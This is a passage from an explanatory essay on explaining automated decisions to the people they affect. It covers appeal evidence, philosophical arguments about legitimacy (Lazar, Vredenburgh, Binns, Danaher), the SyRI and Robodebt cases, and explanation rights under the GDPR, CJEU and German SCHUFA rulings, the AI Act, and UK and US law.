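The numbers are invented, but they show why an office cannot judge its letters by the number of appeals. Both new letters lead to fewer appeals than the bare refusal, but the friendly one leaves five more people without money they are owed, while the specific one leads to 15 more errors being corrected. The office can tell the two apart by the share of appeals that succeed, provided the tribunal's standards stay the same.

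Even a specific letter can discourage people from making an appeal they would win. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that people who treat a counterfactual as advice for their next application assume that the decision was correct. If the office told Marsh that she would qualify with a lower income, she might cut her hours instead of asking where the figure came from.

Appeals also have value beyond the individual case. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes theories that value a litigant's challenge because it corrects errors from theories that value it because it respects her rights and dignity. On the dignity view, using a misleading explanation to talk someone out of an appeal wrongs her even if she would have lost. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that challenges should lead authorities to revise their rules. If ten claimants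 appealed over outdated returns, the office would have good reason to stop its agent from using them. If a letter dissuaded all ten from appealing, the office would miss that warning.

An office could also reduce appeals by making them difficult or pointless. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore calls for a process in which people can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. If the same model reconsiders the same file with the same outdated income, fewer appeals may only mean that claimants have learned that appealing doesn't help.

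### What imagined decisions cannot show

Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented situations. Researchers can change one sentence and keep everything else the same, so they can attribute a change in fairness ratings to a reason in a letter. They also avoid sending worse letters to real people. But the participants lose nothing, and they answer within minutes. A tenant who cannot pay the rent may be angrier and more determined to appeal than her survey answer would suggest, or too exhausted to appeal at all.

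The difference matters most when predicting behaviour. A participant can state an intention to appeal with one click, while a real appeal takes forms, evidence and time. A court cannot use a drop from 5.26 to 4.33 on a seven-point scale to predict how many fewer cases it will receive.

Participants in vignette studies are also told that AI was involved. But in Allegheny County, which had used algorithms in public services for years before it was surveyed, only 8 per cent of residents said they had heard of one. People who do not know about a system cannot trust or distrust it, and telling them about it could lower their trust before any explanation raises it. The survey had a response rate of about 20 per cent, and Lin and colleagues adjusted the results to match the county's population. People interested enough to answer probably knew more than average about the subject, so the true figure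 may be even lower.

Evidence from people with something at stake is scarce. One exception is René Kizilcec's 2016 experiment with students in an online course, who received real grades for their own work. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless the grade came with an explanation of the procedure. Giving them the detailed calculations as well lowered their trust again. The explanations did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected. This supports the prediction that explanations matter most to disappointed people, although a course grade is far less serious than a refused benefit.

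The evidence gap is wider in courts and tribunals. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations focused on efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

A benefits office could begin to test how explanations affect appeals and perceived fairness without giving anyone a worse letter than it sends now. It could randomly assign claimants to receive either its existing letter or one that states the main figures behind the decision, with their dates and sources. It would then count how many claimants appealed and how many succeeded, and ask claimants a month later whether they understood the reason and thought the office had treated them fairly. It would also have to check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed,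 because claimants who trust a wrong decision may not appeal it.

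## Whether an unexplained decision can be legitimate

An experiment can test whether a better letter makes claimants trust the benefits office, but not whether the office has the right to refuse people without giving reasons. Leila Marsh's neighbour also claims housing benefit, but his income really is above the limit. The office correctly refuses him without explanation. He was not entitled to the benefit, so it is not obvious that anyone has wronged him. Four writers give reasons to think something is still wrong, but they disagree about what the office should have explained and to whom.

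### Explanations owed to the public

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, which he defines as one-way control. The office can shape the neighbour's prospects, and he cannot do the same to the office. Lazar thinks good aims are not normally enough to justify such power. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide, which in a democracy comes from the citizens. The argument continues:

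1. Those who govern must follow proper procedures and have proper authority.
2. They meet these standards only if reasonably competent citizens can determine that they do.
3. Citizens can determine this only if those who govern can explain how they make decisions.
4. Therefore, those who govern must be able to explain how they make decisions.

Lazar defends the second premise with a hypothetical example. A town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority, because nobody can check whether she has it.

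The story supports less than the premise claims, because a badge or a public list would solve the constables' problem without anyone needing to know how the computer chose them. The premise is more convincing about procedures, because citizens who cannot find out which rule an office applies cannot tell whether it applies the same rule to everyone.

On this view, the office owes its explanation mainly to the political community. The neighbour may have no complaint of his own, but his fellow citizens do, because they granted the office its power and cannot check how it is used. The office must be able to explain its decision system when asked, but it need not write to every claimant. It has to show what rules and evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who made which choices. It does not have to describe the mathematics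 of its model. It also needs a record that traces each person's authority, including a software contractor's, back to the voters.

Proof that the neighbour's income exceeds the limit would justify the refusal. It would not meet this demand, because it would not show how the office reached the decision or who had the authority to make it.

### Explanations owed to the person affected

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, secret model to evaluate teachers, and some who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to argue that individuals have a right to explanations:

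1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten that interest in institutions that people cannot avoid.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

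One possible objection to the third premise is that evidence of unfairness is enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. To see what is wrong with such a test, they need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job.

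The fourth premise limits what the explanation must contain. A detailed, personal account of every decision would be too burdensome, so Vredenburgh asks for the main rule, the chief reasons for it, and reliable information about how people can satisfy it. Free advisers would help people use this information. The requirement is strictest where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to. In those cases, Vredenburgh would rule out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply.

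The neighbour can now complain too, because without knowing the rule he cannot tell whether he would qualify if he worked fewer hours or his rent rose. Explaining the rule would help Marsh less. She could learn the income limit and the reasons for it and still not know that the office had used an old salary, because that mistake was in her file. An adviser with access to the file could find it.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

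Reuben Binns, who led the comparison of explanation styles for loans and insurance, is concerned with what happens once a decision-maker has given its reasons. A bank might say that its model predicts repayment well, and a refused applicant might answer that other people's debts are no reason to refuse her. In 2018 Binns argued roughly as follows:

1. Accountable decision-makers must justify their systems to the people affected.
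2. Every system rests on assumptions about evidence and fairness that reasonable people dispute.
3. Neither side's own standards should automatically settle the dispute.
4. Therefore, the justification must rest on principles that all reasonable people could accept.

Political philosophers call this requirement public reason and have mostly applied it to laws. A government may not ban something merely because one religion forbids it, since citizens can reasonably reject that religion. Binns extends the idea to automated decisions, including some by private companies. He is less concerned with how a model reached one output than with the aims and assumptions behind it. For example, whether a search engine favours popular or authentic pages may matter more than how it ranked a particular page.

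The requirement also limits what people can complain about. If a letting agency's software stops favouring applicants of one religion, those applicants cannot object to losing their advantage.

Binns's argument is least helpful in leaving citizens to work out which principles they share. An income limit is easy to defend to the neighbour, because most people accept that scarce money should go to the poorest households. Marsh's score is harder to defend. The model counts irregular hours against her, presumably because claims from people with such hours have more often been invalid. The office can appeal to accuracy, and Marsh can appeal to the principle that an authority should judge her on her own conduct. Reasonable people accept both principles, so public reason does not settle which should prevail, although it rules out some bad arguments.

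### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is less optimistic that institutions can provide adequate explanations at all. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. Much of the public debate concerns hidden data collection, which is a matter of privacy. Danaher worries about procedures that people could not follow even if nothing were hidden:

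1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making.

Amazon's warehouses illustrate the process Danaher fears. Software places each item wherever there is free shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchen equipment. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they need the software to find anything. Danaher would not be satisfied if citizens knew only that a tax system picks out likely evaders. He thinks they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead it to pick someone, though they need not know every detail.

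Danaher concludes only that opacity threatens legitimacy, because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures. An algorithm that catches more tax evaders, or shows less bias than officials, may be worth some loss of understanding. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. If so, an office that uses an unreadable model might still be legitimate if, on request, an official decided each refused claim afresh from the documents. The paper also casts doubt on whether algorithms have such duties in the relevant sense, but the city that uses one certainly does.

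The four arguments would require different things of Marsh's city:

| | Who is owed the explanation | What it must cover | What the city might provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar | Mainly the political community | The decision system and who authorised it | A public account of the rules, data and contractors |
| Vredenburgh | The person affected | The rule, the reasons for it and how to satisfy it | A letter stating the income limit, and a free adviser |
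| Binns | The person affected, in terms all reasonable people could accept | The system's aims and assumptions | A defence of using past claims to judge new ones |
| Danaher | Citizens subject to the decisions | The factors the procedure relies on | A list of what raises a score, open to criticism |

Marsh most needs the income figure and its date, but none of these documents would necessarily contain them. Lazar comes closest to requiring their disclosure, because his proper procedures include a chance to see the evidence behind an adverse decision and mount a defence.

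### Whether the demand is a double standard

People often cannot explain their own decisions either, as the shoppers choosing stockings showed. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it is therefore unfair to demand access to a model's inner workings, since nobody asks officials to describe their brains. They support a right to explanation, but think it should require the kind of practical reasons officials give, often a few sentences about the factors that mattered most. They fear that a stricter standard would keep accurate systems out of medicine and law, where they might do the most good.

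In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attacks the argument that, because opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The conclusion does not follow, because if officials and software are equally opaque, perhaps we should expect better explanations from both.

Vredenburgh would agree, since her right applies to any institution that people cannot avoid. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human officials arrest Josef K. and never tell him the charge. Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. Marsh's official may have no insight into her own mind, but she can say which documents she read, which rule she applied and who gave her the power to refuse. The office can answer the same questions about its software if it has kept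 track of what it bought and how it uses the software. Zerilli and colleagues therefore have a good case against demanding a map of the model's parameters, but none of the four arguments requires such a map.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that it is sometimes justified to hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. One likely reason is that software can repeat a single error across many decisions.

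### Accuracy instead of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons, by contrast, had a plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would prevent cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that it was false. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that, in medicine, careful testing often matters more than explanation. If trials show that an opaque diagnostic system is more accurate than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will harm patients.

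Lazar accepts much of this about medicine but thinks it depends on conditions that are often missing when institutions govern people. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. But if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another offence, nobody can find out whether he would have committed it.

A benefits office falls somewhere between the hospital and the court. Investigators could check a random sample of refusals against payslips and bank statements, so the office could measure its accuracy much as London recommends. But the office saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so its interests differ from the claimants'. A high accuracy rate also does not show which refusals are wrong. If the office refuses 10,000 claims a year and 98 per cent of the refusals are correct, 200 people lose money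 they are owed. The 98 per cent figure is a reason to use the system, but those 200 people cannot use it to show that their own refusals were wrong.

The deeper disagreement is over whether good results can make power legitimate. Lazar says citizens would have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Anyone who thinks legitimacy depends only on results will reject that comparison and see nothing wrong with the neighbour's refusal.

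### Whether explanations can do the work of legal reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that software explanations make decisions more careful. They also doubt that these explanations serve two other purposes of legal reasons, which are to help people challenge decisions and to show respect for people as autonomous agents. Most people cannot interpret a chart of feature attributions, and a lender that wants its refusal to stand has little incentive to explain it clearly. It is also uncertain whether software can show anyone respect.

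This is a serious objection to attaching a chart to every refusal letter, but a weaker one to Lazar and Vredenburgh's view, which requires people to defend the rules and systems they choose. A manager who must publicly justify a new scoring rule may think harder before adopting it, just as an official may before signing a refusal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence designers and deployers in this way, though they expect the effect to be small and call for more research.

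They also seem too pessimistic about challenges, since a counterfactual could supply part of Ana Keller's case against her bank.

### SyRI and the need for outside checks

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, combined records from tax, benefits, housing and other public databases to identify people who might be committing fraud. A flag could lead officials to investigate, but it was not proof of fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

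The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. It also had not given the court enough information to verify its description of the system. The law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, the court saw a risk of discrimination that nobody outside the government could check.

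The claimants won without proving that SyRI made mistakes. This supports Lazar's view that power can be defective simply because nobody can verify how those in charge are using it. Parliament had approved the legislation behind SyRI, which gave it formal authorisation. But Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little when people do not know what they are consenting to.

The judgment does not show that every unexplained decision is illegitimate. The court also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of independent review beforehand, and it did not say whether it would have ruled against the law for secrecy alone. A court's reading of a human rights treaty also cannot settle the philosophical question.

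The case also does not show that the government had to publish everything. Lazar suggests that where secrecy serves a real purpose, officials can explain a system to elected representatives in private, as an army might explain its use of AI. Private briefings combined with independent testing might have met some of the court's concerns. They would not satisfy Vredenburgh, because a resident whom SyRI had flagged by mistake would still not know what to correct.

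### Robodebt and the limits of explanation

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare payments, used a method that was easy to understand, unlike SyRI's. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, the government asked for an explanation. People who could not provide one, which often required payslips several years old, could receive a demand for repayment.

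Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for benefits, the system calculates that she was overpaid for 13 fortnights and owes A$6,500, when in fact she owes nothing.

This calculation was easy to understand, but the demands based on it were unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish that she owed the debt. In a later class action, the court found that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people on this basis.

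Explaining how a system reaches its results is therefore not enough to make them legitimate. The arithmetic showed how the debts were calculated but did not justify them. Vredenburgh would also have required the reasons for the rule, and the government could hardly have given a good reason for averaging the earnings of people whose work was irregular. Lazar would have required the explanation to identify the law that permitted the averaging.

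Even the simple explanation was useful. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without a detailed account of their own cases. A general explanation worked because the error was in the rule itself, but it would not have worked for Marsh, because her file contained the error.

But publicity did not stop the scheme. Newspapers were criticising the averaging by January 2017, almost three years before the government abandoned it. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the government neither appealed nor changed its method. The people who brought the cases had their debts set aside, while others kept receiving demands based on the same calculation.

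## Legal rights to an explanation

The people who took Robodebt to court knew how the government had calculated their debts. Ana Keller does not know why her bank refused her a loan, and Leila Marsh does not know where her income figure came from. Both can ask for an explanation, but whether anyone has to give one depends on the country, how much of the decision a machine made, and which organisation did the scoring.

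### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

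Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. The only mention is in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. The legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 do require organisations to give information about the "logic involved", but they must give it when they obtain someone's data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, Keller's bank could satisfy the law by sending every applicant the same leaflet about credit scoring.

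Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and that nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws. Both countries did so before the debate was settled.

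### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells scores to banks and other companies. For years, banks told refused customers who asked for an explanation that the score came from SCHUFA, while SCHUFA told them that the bank had made the decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this organised irresponsibility. Blasek (2025) explains that SCHUFA gave only general information about its scores, on the legal ground that it had made no automated decision of its own.

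In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The ruling places the duty to explain on the agency, which understands the score. Otherwise the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand, and the agency would owe the customer nothing. The companies in Marsh's supply chain could each plead ignorance in much the same way.

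The ruling fits cases in which one organisation scores and another decides. Even if Marsh's city were in the EU, the ruling would be less certain to help her, because the office runs the vendor's model itself and an official then approves the result. Her lawyer could argue that an official who approves almost every refusal above 0.6 draws strongly on the score, so the approval makes no difference. The office would reply that the case concerned a score passed to a third party. The Uber fine does not settle this question, because no one reviewed Uber's decisions.

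### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing EUR 10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency objected that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h).

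The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. The explanation was therefore incomplete, and it also described a different result from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

The 2019 decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, thought the agency had already done enough, although it had added nothing. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list contained:

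- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, as all ages in one band might

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU largely sided with Selbst and Powles. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The information is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

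But the court did not adopt the expert's list. According to paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its model is, the agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how.

The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. A refusal letter that a language model drafts from only the file and the outcome would probably not meet this requirement, however readable it is. It is also doubtful whether an approximation such as LIME meets it wherever the approximation differs from the model.

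In paragraph 62, the court said it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The court did not require this form, however, and it set no rule for choosing among several true counterfactuals, so Keller's bank might still be free to report one that leaves out the arrears.

The general right of access in Article 15 is less well known but would serve her better. It includes a copy of the data and any available information about where the data came from, and the court noted in paragraph 63 that checking whether the data are correct falls under this right. It applies whether an official, a model or both made the decision. Keller would find her namesake's arrears, and Marsh, under the equivalent British rule, would find both the income figure and the old employer's return. However, an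 organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more for a complex request, so the deadline for an appeal may pass before the reply arrives.

The judgment leaves explanations difficult to check. "Equal weighting" was concise and intelligible, and CK discovered that something was wrong only because a very good score was inconsistent with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that matched the outcome, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The expert's longer list would have let her, or someone helping her, redo the calculation. Ordinary readers usually cannot test a short explanation that they can follow, so someone else has to be able to examine the model.

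### Trade secrets

The CJEU has ruled that if an organisation believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the result of the weighing in advance.

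This was a considerable change from 2014, when Germany's highest civil court, applying the law that preceded the GDPR, allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula and weightings secret.

In Keller's case, the bank might claim that the extra 15-point deduction for having both arrears and a recent move is a trade secret. It would have to show the judge the whole rule. The judge could let the bank withhold the numbers from Keller but require it to tell her that both facts counted against her and that the combination led to an extra deduction. The judge could also have an expert confirm that the bank's explanation matches the rule.

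The procedure is slow and requires courts to pay for outside expertise. More than five years passed between the October 2019 decision and the CJEU's ruling, and most people would not litigate that long over a phone contract worth EUR 120 a year.

### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, applied these principles to four claims against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had given its customers about him over the previous twelve months. The table rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–". For enquiries from the same bank, SCHUFA had put the probability that he would meet his obligations as low as 2.13 per cent and as high as 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain the difference.

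The BGH held that a letter like that is inadequate where the right to an explanation applies. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its rating of each type of data and how it weighs the types against one another. These types include past defaults, recent credit applications, the volume of credit in use, the length of the credit history, and general data such as date of birth and number of addresses (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as a tenfold difference between two scores. It cannot refuse to give this explanation simply by calling the weighting a trade secret.

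This seems to go further than the CJEU's example. The man could learn from a counterfactual that he would have got his contract with one fewer default, but not how much his number of addresses counted. German courts may come to expect something closer to a feature attribution.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to explain more without asking whether the scores had done the claimants any harm. The BGH held that the right exists only if another company relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court must now hear the cases again. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the required level of detail remains open. The claimants may get no explanation of their "base scores". SCHUFA maintains that it calculates these only to inform the person concerned, and if it never passes them on,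 nobody can rely on them to refuse a contract.

A refused customer can hardly prove what went on inside a bank, so the BGH made the proof much easier. The customer has to show that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that an adverse decision followed at about the same time. A court will then presume that the decision rested mainly on the score, unless SCHUFA rebuts this. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. The burden sensibly falls on SCHUFA, because it has a business relationship with the bank and can ask it for the real reason.

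Six German appeal courts had required more. One of their decisions, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a mere possibility of influence was not enough. The BGH agrees with that rule but disagrees about how much a customer must prove before the agency has to answer.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), had reached a similar view of the right in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information. The lower court found that the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice after a bad score, and considered that possibility sufficient. The higher court set the ruling aside because nobody had established that the company had made any particular decision about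 him. It did not adopt a presumption like the German one, so an Austrian claimant may have more to prove.

Hubrig objects that under the German judgments people can find out how the scoring system works only after it has harmed them. If a tenant will need a flat in June and wants to know in January what lowers her score, she has no claim until a landlord turns her down. This is a serious loss if Vredenburgh is right that people need explanations partly to plan their lives around the rules.

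The text of the GDPR does not clearly require the restriction. Article 15(1)(h) grants a right to information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, which allows for other cases. One reason for the restriction is that the right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and a person has nothing to contest if no decision has been made about them. Another is that it makes more sense to publish general rules than to explain them in response to millions of individual requests. In spring 2026, SCHUFA began moving to a score with twelve published criteria. This gives the tenant some of what she needs, although Hubrig doubts that the score is as transparent as SCHUFA claims.

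### Three European rights compared

Two newer EU laws also contain explanation rights. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, and Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers credit checks.

| | Who must explain | Degree of automation | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that made the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | Solely automated, including a score on which another company relies heavily | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
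| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer that took the decision | Any decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes it | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review |

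Human involvement matters most under the GDPR. If an employee at Keller's bank reads each file properly before refusing, the decision is not solely automated, and Keller's claim under Article 15(1)(h) fails unless the employee relied mainly on an outside agency's score. This gives banks an odd incentive to add a reviewer, because doing so can remove the duty to explain. Adding a reviewer does not remove that duty under either of the newer rights.

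The Consumer Credit Directive would probably help Keller most. She can ask the bank itself for an explanation, she does not have to show how much a machine decided, and she can demand that the bank review both the assessment and the decision. The bank must also tell her about these rights. But the directive covers only consumer credit and works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 20 November 2025 and must apply from 20 November 2026. Germany missed the first deadline, and a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

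Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. A person has a right to an explanation only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If Marsh lived in the EU, the official's approval would not defeat her claim. The article applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the right.

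Article 86 also covers only AI systems, a limit the GDPR does not have. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If employees at Keller's bank chose the deductions of 20, 10 and 15 points themselves, their scorecard would probably fall outside Article 86. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it too if it had happened in Europe.

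### Whether Article 86 already applies

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Whether it also postponed Article 86 depends on the revised Article 113, which sets the AI Act's starting dates. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and most duties of providers and deployers. The proposal did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. If the final text kept that list of sections, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

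Even then, a deployer could dispute that the right has any effect yet. Article 86 concerns a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in a postponed section. The deployer would argue that no such system exists in law until December 2027. A claimant would reply that Annex III is already part of the Act and that the deployer's reading deprives Article 86 of effect even though legislators did not change its date. The claimant's argument seems a little stronger to the extent that courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, but a claimant could not count on winning with it.

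The postponed sections also require providers to tell deployers how to interpret a system's output, and require deployers to keep the system's logs. An office that has to explain a decision before those duties begin may not have the information it needs.

### Britain and the United States

Marsh is paid in pounds, so British law would govern her claim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now make significant decisions by machine alone in many more circumstances, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles do not specify what the information must contain. British courts may consider the CJEU's rulings of 2023 and 2025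 but do not have to follow them.

The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". That wording could help Marsh, because a court might well find that the official's hurried approval was not meaningful. She would then have the right to ask for a proper human decision. If the court found that the approval was meaningful, she would have to rely on her general right to see her data and on housing benefit law.

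American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use computers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender must notify an applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not state only that she failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons.

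Keller's notice might list "delinquent past or present credit obligations", a phrase from the official sample form. Because the record of her arrears came from a credit agency, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would require the bank to name the agency and tell her she could get a free copy of her report and dispute it. For a mistake like hers, this is quicker and more useful than most of what the GDPR offers. But the bank does not have to explain how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the result, and she has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

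The problem of baselines also arises under the American rules. The official commentary lets a lender find its principal reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. At Keller's bank, the people who only just pass have recently moved and have no arrears, so her only disadvantage in the first comparison is her arrears. In the second, her move would probably count against her as well. A notice based on either comparison would be lawful and true.

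State laws go beyond credit. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, the AI system's contribution to it, and the type and source of the data, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it and then, in 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 and keeps the requirements for notice, correction of wrong data and human review. In California, regulations under the state's privacy law give people access to information about the logic of automated technology and how it produced their outcome. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them, as it can the GDPR's rules, by giving a capable employee real authority over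 each decision. The employee must, however, be able to interpret the output, consider other information and change the result.

### Whether technical explanations satisfy these laws

None of these laws names a method such as SHAP or LIME. State and colleagues asked legal experts to assess several kinds of explanation for an invented credit application, including SHAP attributions and counterfactual-style comparisons. They collected nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

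Nine people cannot represent the legal profession, and the researchers designed the study before the AI Act included a right to an explanation. The finding is still a problem for developers, because if people who worked on law and AI struggled with a chart of attributions, a refused applicant is unlikely to find it "concise" and "intelligible" in the CJEU's sense.

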